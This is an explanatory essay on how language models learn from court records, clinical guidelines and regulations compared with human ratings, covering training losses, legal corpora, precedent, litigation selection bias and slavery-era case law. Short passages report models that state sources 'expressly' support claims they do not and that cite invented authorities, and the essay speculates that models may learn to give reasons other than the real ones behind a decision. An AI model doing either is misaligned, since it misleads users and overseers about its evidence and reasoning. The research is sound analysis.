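# What models inherit from training on court records, clinical guidelines and regulatory text

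## How does a model learn from institutional text, and how from human ratings?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train it in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model processes trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts them well. During post-training, developers use worked examples, ratings and rewards to shape how the model answers questions and carries out tasks.

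Models learn from human judgment both in pretraining and in later training on ratings, but the judgments come from different people. Some pretraining text is institutional, meaning that courts, legislatures, agencies, professional bodies and hospitals produce it in the course of their work. Ratings come from individuals, who compare answers that a model has written and pick the one they think better. Either can serve as an alignment signal, which is any data or score that developers use in training to steer how a model behaves. Developers collect ratings for that purpose, whereas most institutional text is simply part of the pretraining data, and a model learns whatever it teaches about conduct along with grammar and facts. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey a research programme that would use law deliberately for alignment, by building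 AI systems that follow legal rules and borrow legal methods of reasoning.

### What institutions write

Judges write long opinions that explain and justify their decisions. The parties to a case file many documents, including briefs that argue their side, motions and exhibits, and the court keeps a docket, a dated log of every step in the case. Legislatures write statutes, and agencies write regulations that fill in the details. Professional medical bodies issue clinical practice guidelines, which are recommendations on diagnosis or treatment that are usually graded by the strength of the evidence. Clinicians write notes about their patients.

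Statutes, regulations and guidelines set out what people should do, while dockets and patient notes record what people did. The two can disagree. For example, a guideline may recommend one dose of a painkiller when the notes from a busy ward show doctors giving less. A model trained on both then gets conflicting information about how to treat the same patient.

A court opinion records one dispute and its result, and where it counts as precedent it also supplies a rule for later cases. But legal archives also hold a lot of text with no authority. CourtListener, a free database of US case law, contains concurring and dissenting opinions as well as the majority's, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). Archives also hold briefs from both the winning and losing parties, and bills that never passed, which look much like those that did. A lawyer knows which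 of these texts carry authority, but a model has only the cues in the text to tell them apart.

### Learning by prediction

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe pretraining as learning to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. The training algorithm measures failure with a number, the loss, and adjusts the model to bring it down. For a single token:

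loss = −log p(actual next token, given all the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The total loss is the sum or average over every token in the corpus.

Suppose a sentence in an appeal court's opinion begins "The judgment of the district court is", and the model gives "affirmed" a probability of 0.6 and "reversed" 0.3. The loss (using natural logarithms) is 0.51 if the next word is "affirmed" and 1.20 if it is "reversed". Over thousands of similar sentences, the model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match how often each word follows. So if a court nearly always refused a certain kind of claim, a model trained on its opinions gets the lowest loss by giving refusal a high probability, whether or not the court was right to refuse.

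### Learning from ratings

With ratings, the raw material is a pair of answers to the same question and a note of which one the rater preferred. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score r. The loss for one pair is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−d), turns any difference d into a number between 0 and 1, which we can treat as the probability that the rater prefers the first answer.

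A rater compares two answers to a tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit. One explains the usual rule and suggests asking for an itemised list of deductions, while the other only recommends hiring a lawyer. The rater picks the first. If the reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the sigmoid of that is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the difference would be −0.8, the sigmoid 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The size of the gradient on each score is one minus the sigmoid, so it is 0.69 for the wrong ranking and 0.31 for the right one. Training still adjusts the scores when the ranking is right, because a wider gap lowers the loss further, to 0.13 at a difference of 2.

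The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so the reward model learns to rank one answer above another but not whether either is good enough. The loss is also the same whether the rater chose an answer on sound legal grounds or just liked its friendlier tone.

The developers then have the language model write new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards answers that score higher. A shortcut, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and applies a loss of the same form to the language model's own probabilities. Kolt and colleagues write that current practice mixes human and AI-generated feedback, both checked against specifications that developers typically write themselves.

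Post-training takes far less computing time than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model whose makers released all of its training data, reports about 47 days for pretraining and its follow-on stages and about 9 days for post-training. But post-training comes last, and it can suppress or amplify much of what the model learned earlier.

### Where institutional text comes in

Most institutional text reaches a model in pretraining, mixed with other text. A developer who wants a specialist model can then continue next-token training on a narrower corpus, such as case law or hospital records. Developers can also train the model on past decisions as labelled examples. The input is the facts of a case, the target is what the judge or doctor decided, and the loss penalises any other answer, so the past decision is correct by definition. Finally, developers can build a reward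 from a legal rule or a guideline and use it in place of a rater's preference.

An early open corpus shows what such text looks like in bulk. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), in *Pile of Law*, gathered about 256 GB of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources, most of them American. These are its largest parts, together with two of the smaller ones that bear on the balance between rules and records:

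| Material | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Court opinions from CourtListener | 79 GB |
| Docket entries and filings from CourtListener | 70 GB |
| Contracts | 56 GB |
| Decisions on veterans' benefit appeals | 18 GB |
| State and federal statutes | 9 GB |
| Congressional hearings | 8 GB |
| Code of Federal Regulations | 0.9 GB |

Opinions and filings make up well over half of the Pile of Law, so a model trained on it is exposed to law mainly as courts and litigants use it. These documents contain roughly fourteen times as much text as the statutes and federal regulations, which together come to about 10 GB.

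Some of the contents are less legal than the name suggests. The roughly 840,000 veterans' decisions mostly concern how severe a disability is or whether military service caused it, so they contain a lot of medical argument. The corpus also includes questions and answers from two legal-advice forums on Reddit. Henderson and colleagues kept only threads with at least one answer that had more than eight net upvotes, so users' votes helped select a small part of the corpus.

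### Law and medicine in the open corpora of 2025 and 2026

General models train on far broader mixtures, in which institutional text is a small share. The clearest breakdown comes from Kandpal and colleagues, who built the Common Pile from 30 sources of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two Comma models on a filtered version. US case law made up 1.94% of the training mix, or about 19 billion tokens. UK parliamentary debates made up 1.44%, documents from the US federal rule-making site Regulations.gov 0.76%, and other US government publications 0.23%. Together, these sources made up about 4.4% of the mix, excluding patents.

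These shares partly reflect choices about weighting. The Comma model trained on 1 trillion tokens was given the case law once, the Regulations.gov documents six times, and only a quarter of the other government publications. The version trained on 2 trillion tokens made two passes over that whole mixture. Kandpal and colleagues set the weights by training small models on individual sources and scoring them on general-knowledge and common-sense tests, and they assumed that the smallest sources were of high quality. For the final phase of training, they kept only the sources they rated best, which excluded all of the case law, regulations and parliamentary debates.

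Medicine is better represented, but through research papers. Articles from PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical papers, made up 3.68% of the Comma mix. A general collection of research papers made up another 27%, and about 39% of the papers in that collection are labeled as medicine, compared with half a percent for law. None of the 30 sources is devoted to clinical guidelines or patient notes. Some guidelines are presumably included anyway, since professional bodies often publish them in journals.

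Other open corpora have no dedicated legal or clinical source. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven parts of the pretraining data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3: web pages, two sets of academic papers, two of mathematics, an encyclopedia and code. The main pretraining mix for *Olmo 3* is 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and 13.6% from academic PDFs. Its developers removed PDFs that link medical or other personal details to a particular individual if the document was of a type not meant for the public. This filter should remove a stray hospital record but keep a published case report.

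These models must therefore learn law and medicine mostly from the web. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and found that 3.1% was on crime and law and 6.5% on health. Those shares include news stories, blogs and law firms' advertising, so the institutional part must be smaller. A separate "legal notices" category, at 0.6%, covers text such as terms of service and privacy policies. Applying a popular quality filter that selects for educational value raised the share on health to 14.3% and lowered the share on crime and law to 2.2%.

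A filter for offensive language can delete a civil rights ruling and keep a racist one if its threshold is set carelessly. Henderson and colleagues ran four such filters on quotations from the US Supreme Court. A passage from *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the court quoted a ban on interracial marriage to strike it down, scored between 0.52 and 0.94 for toxicity. A passage from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which denied citizenship to the descendants of enslaved Africans, scored between 0.26 and 0.54.

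Developers who want more government text can find it. *Common Corpus* (2025) includes an open-government collection of about 407 billion tokens, and *The German Commons* (2025) draws on German federal statutes, parliamentary papers and federal court decisions. The makers of the best-known commercial models do not publish comparable lists, so it is much harder to establish what those models train on.

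### What a model can inherit, and how anyone would know

"The model learned it from court records" can mean several things. The model may have picked up a fact, such as the deadline for filing an appeal. It may have picked up a pattern of decision, such as the result the appeals board usually reached for veterans with a certain injury and service history. Or it may have acquired a general disposition, such as a habit of giving reasons or of deferring to whoever decided last, which shows up even in conversations unrelated to law. Dispositions are much harder to trace to a source than facts are, since many kinds of writing could produce the same habit, while a fact is easy to check against the records.

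The best evidence comes from training a model only on the text in question. Henderson and colleagues did this with a BERT model, an older design that learns by filling in blanks rather than by continuing a text, and compared it with a standard BERT on tasks such as predicting when a court would hide a litigant's name. A more controlled comparison trains otherwise identical models on different data. Kandpal and colleagues did this with models of 1.7 billion parameters, training each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. They then removed one source, a set of curated task examples, from their own training mix, which noticeably lowered the score on only one of seven tests. The same design would work for case law. However, such models are small and narrow, and a behavior that appears in one of them may disappear in a large model trained on varied text and then post-trained for months.

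The next best method is to search an open training set for the text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on what language models write about themselves, counted set phrases in two large pretraining corpora and in OLMo 2's post-training data. It reports that one of the corpora was only a stand-in for the mixture OLMo 2 was trained on, and that the preference data counts included both chosen and rejected answers, so a phrase could be common there because raters kept rejecting it. Finding a court's exact words in a model's training set shows only that the model had the chance to learn from them. Showing that it did takes a further experiment, such as retraining without the passage.

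The weakest evidence is also by far the most common, and it comes from testing a finished general model. For example, a researcher might give a chatbot made-up benefit claims, find that it turns down the same kinds of claimant that an appeals board used to turn down, and conclude that it absorbed the board's habits. That may be right, but the chatbot's training data probably also included newspaper reports about the board, lawyers' blogs and angry forum posts, any of which could carry the same pattern. Post-training also changed the chatbot, and raters who like cautious answers might have produced many refusals even if the board's decisions had no effect. The researcher usually cannot inspect the training data or compare the chatbot with an otherwise identical one that never saw those decisions. The test can therefore establish what the chatbot does, which is often what matters to the person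 whose claim it is assessing, but not which of the possible causes is responsible.

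## What do these texts contain that a rating does not?

The tenant who asked a chatbot about a withheld deposit leaves a small record in a preference dataset: the question, the two answers, and the rater's choice between them. Some developers also collect a written comment from the rater, but the standard reward-model loss does not use it.

Now suppose the quarrel goes to court in an invented state where landlords have 30 days by law to send a list of deductions. This landlord kept the whole $1,500 and sent the list after 40 days. The trial judge ruled for the landlord, the tenant appealed, and three appeal judges ruled two to one for the tenant.

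| Part of the opinion | What the judges wrote | What the rating has in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The list came ten days late; the carpet was stained, and eight years old | Whatever the tenant typed |
| Arguments | Landlord: the tenant left no forwarding address for two weeks. Tenant: the landlord had a phone number | Nothing from the landlord, who took no part |
| Burden of proof | A landlord who keeps a deposit must prove the damage and the reason for any delay | None; the rater picks the answer that seems better |
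| Authorities | The statute, and an earlier decision excusing a landlord who was in hospital | Any that the answer mentions, which the rater may not check |
| Holding | A landlord who sends the list late without good reason must return the whole deposit | One answer beat another |
| Dissent | The statute sets no such penalty, so the landlord should keep the cost of cleaning | Perhaps a second rater's opposite vote, without reasons |
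| Possible appeal | The landlord may ask the state supreme court to hear the case | None |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the rater, who had to judge two pieces of advice, not decide who should get the money. Still, a reader of the opinion can work out which facts mattered. If the list had arrived on day 29, or the landlord had spent the month in hospital, the tenant might well have lost. A reward model has to infer such conditions from thousands of other comparisons, and perhaps none of them varies the date.

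Much of an opinion explains how the judges reached the result. Hearing both sides, giving reasons and meeting a burden of proof are procedural values, and judges sometimes state them as rules, as with the landlord's duty to prove the damage. More often, these values appear in how the opinion is organized. The judges set out the losing side's best argument before they reject it, and the court publishes the dissent with the majority opinion. A model trained to predict the text of thousands of opinions gets a lot of practice at stating an argument and then answering it. Raters may also like answers that do this, but their votes alone would not show whether they liked the reasoning or the length.

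### Guidelines and regulations

Suppose a chatbot user who has had a sore back for a week asks about a scan, and the rater prefers the answer that advises waiting. A hypothetical guideline with the same advice might recommend against routine imaging for adults with new low back pain and no warning signs. It might also label this a strong recommendation based on moderate-certainty evidence, exclude cases where the doctor suspects cancer, infection or a fracture, and give 2029 as its review date.

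A clinical guideline states which patients a recommendation applies to. A rating leaves this out, so nothing in it stops a model from giving the same advice to someone with a history of cancer. A rating also leaves out the guideline's two grades. The certainty of the evidence is how far the panel trusts the studies, while the strength of the recommendation reflects how sure the panel is that following it does more good than harm. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the alternative is probably death. A rating has at most a timestamp, whereas a guideline has a review date to show that its advice may go out of date.

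Regulations come with reasons, at least when they are first published. A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final text. Suppose an agency proposes that every hospital report patient falls within 24 hours. Small rural hospitals reply that they have no office staff at weekends, and a patients' group objects to any delay. The agency settles on 24 hours for large hospitals and 72 for small ones, and explains why in the notice that accompanies the final rule.

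The Code of Federal Regulations would then contain the two numbers and little of the argument. A model trained on the Code alone would learn roughly as much about the reason for the exception as it would from a rating. To learn the reason, it would also need the proposal, the comments and the agency's reply.

### How precedent ties documents together

Once the court publishes the deposit ruling, judges can use it to decide other cases. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, treats a precedent as both an example and a rule for later decisions, and says its special force is that judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. A higher court's decisions bind the courts below it, and a court's earlier decisions also bind its later ones, though less absolutely. Trial judges in the invented state must now order landlords to return the deposit when the list is late without good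 reason, even if they think the dissent was right.

Later judges have several ways to limit the ruling. A year later, another landlord sends the list late because the tenant gave a false address. The judge can distinguish the earlier ruling by explaining that it does not cover this case because the facts differ in a way that matters. Another panel might criticise the ruling but leave it standing. Five years later, the state supreme court agrees with the old dissent and overrules the decision, so it is no longer good law. But nobody edits the old opinion, so its order that the landlord return the whole deposit still reads as confidently as before.

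Lawyers pay for services called citators to track how later cases treat earlier ones. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) uses 239 pairs of cases in which a citator had flagged the later case as negative towards the earlier one. The later case distinguished the earlier one in 132 pairs and overruled it in only 6. In 18 more, it acknowledged that the earlier case had been overruled elsewhere. More than one label was acceptable in 46 pairs, so even experts cannot always say exactly what one case did to another.

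Ratings have no such links, because developers usually treat them as independent. The reward model's loss over a dataset is the sum of the losses for each pair, so no term connects one pair to another and their order does not affect the total. If a hundred raters preferred a cautious answer in March and forty preferred a direct one in June, the reward model scores the cautious answer higher, whatever happened in between. Later raters can outnumber earlier ones, but they cannot use a rating to overrule an earlier one or explain why it does not apply.

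### What next-word training can recover

The pretraining loss is also a sum, over tokens, and it has no term for a court's rank or a decision's date. A model learns the links between cases only as far as they help it predict words. Within a single document they help a lot, because judges name the cases they follow and explain why they don't follow others. The vocabulary is easy to learn. In *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025), models trained on 2,000 labelled sentences were tested on 400 and did very well at recognising the ones that changed earlier law. The task was fairly easy, since the negative examples were randomly chosen sentences.

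Links between documents are harder for a model to learn. Developers commonly fill a model's input by joining unrelated documents end to end, and *In-context Pretraining* (2023) points out that random joining gives the model nothing to learn beyond what each document offers alone. *LinkBERT* (2022) instead put linked documents into the same input so that the model could learn things that span both. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a paper on hospital records, cites evidence that grouping related documents works better than joining them at random. A developer could deliberately put the deposit ruling next to the decision that overruled it, a pairing that random joining would almost never produce.

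The order in which a text names two cases also matters. A decision that overrules another typically names itself at the top and its target further down, so the model gets practice at going from the new case to the old one. A user who has the old case needs the reverse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on made-up facts in one direction, such as that a named person directed a certain film, and then asked for the person given the film. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy was near zero. Their models were small, and each test fact appeared in one direction only. A famous overruling appears in both orders in thousands of texts, and lawyers who cite an overruled case are supposed to add "overruled by" and the name of the later one. So I expect this problem mostly with obscure cases, such as a state court's ruling on deposits.

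In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) gave 21 models legal questions drawn from 1,000 real US opinions and asked them to name the authorities the court had cited, without using a search tool. None scored above 7 out of 100, though a court's own list is not the only good one, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. On tasks of this kind, 20 of the 21 models named a specific case or citation, rather than abstaining, in more than 94% of their low-scoring answers. The prompt told the models to list authorities directly, which would have encouraged this. Wrong answers like these also cause trouble in real courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

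Models do much better when they are given the documents. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% with the two acts supplied. When the researchers altered the acts to mislead it, accuracy fell to 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing, although the prompt allowed the model to disregard misleading context. Court opinions seem harder to read than EU acts. When Demir and Canbaz supplied the paragraphs in which one case discussed another, the best model chose the right one of five broad labels 79.1% of the time.

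Pretraining alone presents both an overruled opinion and a valid one as examples of how judges decide, and the training data may well contain more text supporting the overruled one. A chatbot with a good legal database can make up for much of what training missed.

### Privacy and offensive language in the Pile of Law

Some of the norms in legal text show up as omissions. Henderson and colleagues, who collected the Pile of Law, compared what courts and agencies leave out of the public record. Virtually every jurisdiction they examined protects the identity of minors, and none normally publishes bank account numbers or dates of birth. But German judgments omit everything that identifies the parties, while US courts name people in ordinary civil cases and generally let those who allege sexual assault use a pseudonym. Practice differs even between two US agencies that both assess disabilities.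 About 26% of the Labor Department's compensation decisions named a physician, against 0.36% of decisions in veterans' cases. Henderson and colleagues connect this difference to physician fraud, which is more common in workers' compensation and gives the public a reason to want names.

The norm for offensive language depends on who is speaking. Professional rules forbid judges and lawyers to use slurs, but a judge in a discrimination case may quote exactly what a supervisor said. Modern opinions therefore contain slurs mostly as quoted evidence, while in older opinions judges also used them themselves. The rules do not cover politer forms of prejudice, and Henderson and colleagues could not measure how much of that prejudice the corpus contains.

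A model also needs enough surrounding text to recognise a quotation. Some models of the time could read only 512 tokens, and if quoted abuse filled most of that window, the model would learn it as ordinary speech. But more context can also make automatic filters underrate offensive text. When Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that one filter scored as most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each, the scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points, even for some passages that were plainly offensive in context.

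Henderson and colleagues also tested in 2022 whether a model could learn the rules on names from the documents. The US Board of Immigration Appeals publishes some decisions with the applicant's full name and others with initials. They split the decisions into paragraphs, masked the words that referred to the applicant, and trained a small BERT-type model to predict whether the board had used initials. The model reached an F1 score of about 80%, which combines the share of true cases it found with the share of its positive predictions that were correct.

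Henderson and colleagues tested what the model had picked up by adding one sentence to each of a set of short biographies from an unrelated dataset. The model became more likely to recommend initials if the sentence described the person as an asylum seeker or a victim of torture, and less likely if it mentioned a criminal offence. Federal regulations similarly protect information about asylum claims but allow disclosure when there is a criminal proceeding. However, the words that best predicted initials also included a lot of general legal language, which the researchers took as a sign that something other than privacy was still influencing the predictions.

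That model was trained on labels, so the result shows that a model can learn the norm when trained to look for it. A companion experiment comes closer to ordinary pretraining. Henderson and colleagues collected about 500 paragraphs in which a court had used "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe", made 100 copies of each with random real names, and compared the probabilities that two models assigned to each version. The model pretrained on the Pile of Law favoured the pseudonym by about 3 points more than a standard BERT did. It slightly overpredicted "Jane Doe" in all contexts, but the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Both experiments used small models of an older design, and neither tested whether a chatbot would withhold a name from someone who asked for it.

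### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A judge's written reasons are harder to take at face value than whether the court withheld a name, because they are the judge's own account of why one side won. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a lightly altered appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and points of law and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

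Later experiments gave mixed results. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries and found no effect of precedent. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, ran experiments with Chinese judges and found that irrelevant factors did sway decisions, and that judges could draw on a range of legal techniques to justify the result. The size of the sympathy effect is therefore uncertain, but the gap between what influences judges' decisions and the reasons they write seems real enough to be a concern.

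If a sympathetic detail in the facts tends to go with a better result, a model trained on such opinions has to learn that association, but never mention it, to predict both the result and the reasons well. Many opinions also give the result in the opening paragraph, so the model practices producing reasons for a decision that is already fixed. It could end up giving reasons other than the ones that determined its decision.

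Models can write as if they had checked a source when they have not. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered the page numbers in real legal citations, gave models the text of the wrong page, and asked whether it supported the claim. Across fourteen configurations, the models caught 37% to 61% of these errors in court opinions. In roughly two thirds of the misses, the model's explanation used wording such as "expressly states" to describe the page's support for the claim. Among GPT-5's misses where the original passage contained a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. Verma did not trace this habit to court text, and it could equally have come from raters who reward confident answers.

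There is also evidence that writing reasons changes decisions. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) found that Chinese judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by an irrelevant stimulus, but that delegating the writing reinforced the bias. According to a summary on Bar-Ilan University's website, *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) found that judges who write reasons lean more towards formalism, meaning that they apply the stated rule and give less weight to fairness in the particular case. So writing reasons has some real effect, at least when the judge writes them before deciding.

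That condition is becoming less common in some places. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a court in Shenzhen where the judge decides, a language model writes reasoning to support the decision, and the judge revises it. They suspected that this would reinforce judges' prior beliefs, but their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence. Zheng (2026) reports that Shenzhen's judges handled 50% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 with the help of an AI system, and that dozens more Chinese cities will adopt it. Future models may therefore train on opinions whose reasoning another model wrote after the judge had decided.

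Many court decisions come without reasons. Engel (2025), in *The Blank Sheet*, reports that the German Constitutional Court gives no reasons for more than 90% of its rulings and does not publish those rulings. A model trained on the published opinions therefore gets only examples in which the court explains itself. These examples make the procedure look better than it is and are a poor guide to how the court handles an ordinary complaint.

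Published reasons have consequences even if they are rationalisations, and whether or not they make a decision legitimate. If the two judges in the deposit case simply disliked the landlord, their rule about late lists still binds the next trial judge, even when the landlord in that case is likeable. Nobody can hold a rater to a past choice in this way. Researchers can test whether a model has learned to apply such a rule or only to repeat its wording by varying the facts of the case. The model's answer should change when they alter the day the list arrived, but not when they alter the landlord's manners.

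## Who is missing from the record?

The tenant in the deposit case was unusual in going to court. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. Many of these problems never reach a court, so a model trained on court archives cannot learn how they ended.

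### From a quarrel to a published opinion

Even when a tenant does complain, the two sides usually settle. George Priest and Benjamin Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained why the disputes that settle differ from those that reach a judge. The tenant will accept any offer worth more than going to trial, and the landlord will pay any sum that costs less than going to trial. In a simplified version of their model, settlement fails when:

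(tenant's estimate of the tenant's chance − landlord's estimate of it) × amount at stake > both sides' trial costs added together

Suppose the deposit is $1,500 and a trial would cost each side $300. The combined cost is 40% of the deposit, so they go to trial only if the tenant's estimate of her chance of winning is more than 40 percentage points above the landlord's estimate of it. A landlord who never sent a list can see that the tenant will win, so their estimates are similar and they settle. They also settle when the tenant has plainly wrecked the flat. The disputes that reach trial tend to be close cases, where both sides can easily be optimistic. If the two sides have equal stakes and equally good information, the tenants' win rate at trial approaches 50% as trials become rarer, however generous the law is to tenants.

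Here is a made-up example with 1,000 deposit disputes. It assumes that judges get the clear cases right and split the close ones evenly.

| Stage | Tenant clearly right | Close | Landlord clearly right | Total | Tenant's win rate if judges decided them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 600 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 65% |
| Lawsuits | 150 | 50 | 50 | 250 | 70% |
| Trials | 10 | 24 | 6 | 40 | 55% |
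| Appeals | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| Published opinions | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% |

In the four opinions a model would train on, tenants win half the time, although the law favours them in 65% of the disputes. All four are also close cases, so the model might tell a tenant with a clear claim that the result depends on a delicate weighing of the facts.

Real win rates often differ from 50%, partly because the stakes are rarely equal. Marc Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, pointed out that parties who are often in court care about future rules as well as money. A company with 5,000 flats can settle with a tenant whose case might set a bad precedent and fight one it expects to beat. A tenant with one deposit at stake has little reason to refuse a good offer for the sake of future tenants. The published rules could therefore favour landlords even if every judge were fair. Win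 rates are still somewhat useful. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, showed that under the standard models of settlement, a change in the law that helps plaintiffs still tends to raise their win rate at trial.

Some cases end without bargaining because the defendant doesn't respond, and the court then normally enters a default judgment for the plaintiff. The docket records the judgment, but usually includes no discussion of whether the plaintiff's claim was valid. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) found that more than 70% of debt-collection suits ended in a default judgment for the collector in the places with data.

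Most criminal cases end in a plea bargain. According to the Pew Research Center, 89.5% of US federal criminal defendants pleaded guilty in the 2022 fiscal year, and only 2.3% went to trial. Many plea agreements waive most rights to appeal, so appellate opinions on criminal law come disproportionately from the small group of defendants who refused a deal or kept the right to challenge one.

Even a decided appeal may leave little written record. US federal appeals courts mark well over 80% of their opinions as unpublished, meaning they do not bind later courts. The term is outdated, since the courts post these opinions online and a corpus can include them. State trial judges, who handle far more cases, often write no opinion. Adding dockets to a corpus, as the Pile of Law does, restores some of the settled and defaulted cases, but usually without the settlement terms or the defendant's side.

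### Enslaved people in the case reports

People can also appear in the record without having had any say in it. In *Citing Slavery* (2020), the law professor Justin Simard showed that American judges still rely on decisions from disputes over enslaved people. The Citing Slavery Project, which Simard founded at Michigan State University, defines a "slave case" as one in which an enslaved person was a party or was property related to the dispute. According to *Slavery's Legacy in Michigan Law* (Maxwell and Simard, 2025), the project has collected more than 15,000 such cases and more than 50,000 citations to them by judges and lawyers. In about 80% of the citing cases, the court did not acknowledge that the earlier case involved slavery.

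Most of these disputes were about wills, debts or sales, and the parties took the lawfulness of slavery for granted. Lawyers treated a warranty on an enslaved person like a warranty on a horse. The enslaved person usually appears as an item that two other people are fighting over, often without a name. Bicoy, Maxwell and colleagues compiled the published decisions of northern state courts and found that just under half (139) named at least one enslaved person.

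Maxwell and Simard trace how one such case became ordinary commercial law. In *Dunbar v. Williams* (1813), a New York doctor sought payment from a slaveholder for treating an enslaved patient without the slaveholder's knowledge. The court refused, partly because it considered the treatment unnecessary. In 1843 a Michigan court deciding a dispute over 65 kegs of nails and a barrel of apples relied on *Dunbar* for the principle that nobody can put you in debt by doing something without your consent. New Hampshire's supreme court cited the Michigan decision in 1985.

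Judges also cite notorious cases in this way. *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842) overturned the conviction of a man who had seized a Black family in a free state and taken them into slavery. Later rulings have cited it 274 times, mostly on property law and the boundary between state and federal power, according to the Associated Press's *Law school project finds slavery citations still being used today* (2025). In The Conversation, Simard describes a federal appeals judge who cited *Prigg* in 2016 in a case about betting on college sports, without mentioning that *Prigg* was about slavery.

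Simard (2023), in *The Precedential Weight of Slavery*, estimated how far these chains reach. Simard drew 200 slave cases at random and traced later citations to them through the Caselaw Access Project, Harvard's digital collection of nearly seven million US cases and also a source of case law for the Common Pile. On average, 8.6 later cases cited each one directly. Another 19,798 cases cited one of those later cases. Simard scaled this up to about 11,000 slave cases, which gave roughly a million cases two citations away. On this estimate, 18% of published American decisions are slave cases or within two citations of one.

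The true share is probably lower. Many later cases are two steps away from several slave cases, so scaling up from a sample of 200 counts them more than once. As Simard acknowledges, the method also gives a passing mention the same weight as a full discussion, and the second link in a chain may concern a different legal point from the first. Simard's comparison sample, 200 cases of every kind from before 1866, had 27,794 cases two steps away, even more than the slave-case sample. The study is therefore good evidence for Simard's main claim, that lawyers treated slave cases as normal law, but it cannot show in how many of those million cases slavery changed the rule.

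### How exclusion survives in a neutral rule

Simard's best example of a changed rule comes from the law of wills. John Townshend of Maryland left a will freeing the people he had enslaved, because he believed that God would otherwise punish him. His relatives called this an insane delusion, and in 1848 the Maryland Court of Appeals struck down the will. It was one of the first American appellate courts to recognise the "insane delusion" rule, which invalidates parts of a will that result from derangement and is still applied by courts across the United States. Simard infers from how courts of the time treated such wills that hostility to freeing enslaved people probably influenced the Maryland judges, which seems reasonable.

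A modern opinion can state this rule in a sentence without an offensive word or any mention of race, so a toxicity filter would have nothing to detect. The original cases can contain nearly as little explicit language. *Swigert v. Bank of Kentucky* (1856) concerned a mortgage on enslaved people, yet the word "slaves" appears once in its 23 pages. Simard found cases by searching for "slave" and similar words, and warns that the search probably missed some because not every opinion specifies what kind of property was at issue. Deleting every document that contains "slave" would make matters worse, because it would remove decisions that freed people and keep the later opinions that repeat a rule without its history.

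The history can matter even to someone who only wants to know the law. *Citation, Slavery, and the Law as Choice* (Ziff, 2023) describes a dispute over papers that Colonel Charles Johnson lent to the North Carolina Historical Commission in 1910. Johnson's descendants asked for them back a century later. The state argued that the loan had ended when Johnson died and that the papers then became its property. It relied almost entirely on *Largent v. Berry* (1856), in which the lent property was a person, although the case looks like an ordinary one about lent property. In 2012 the state's appeals court held that *Largent* reflected the special law on transfers of slaves from parent to child and did not apply to loans in general. The state's lawyers had described this background in their brief. A model that had learned only the rule would be even less likely to notice the problem.

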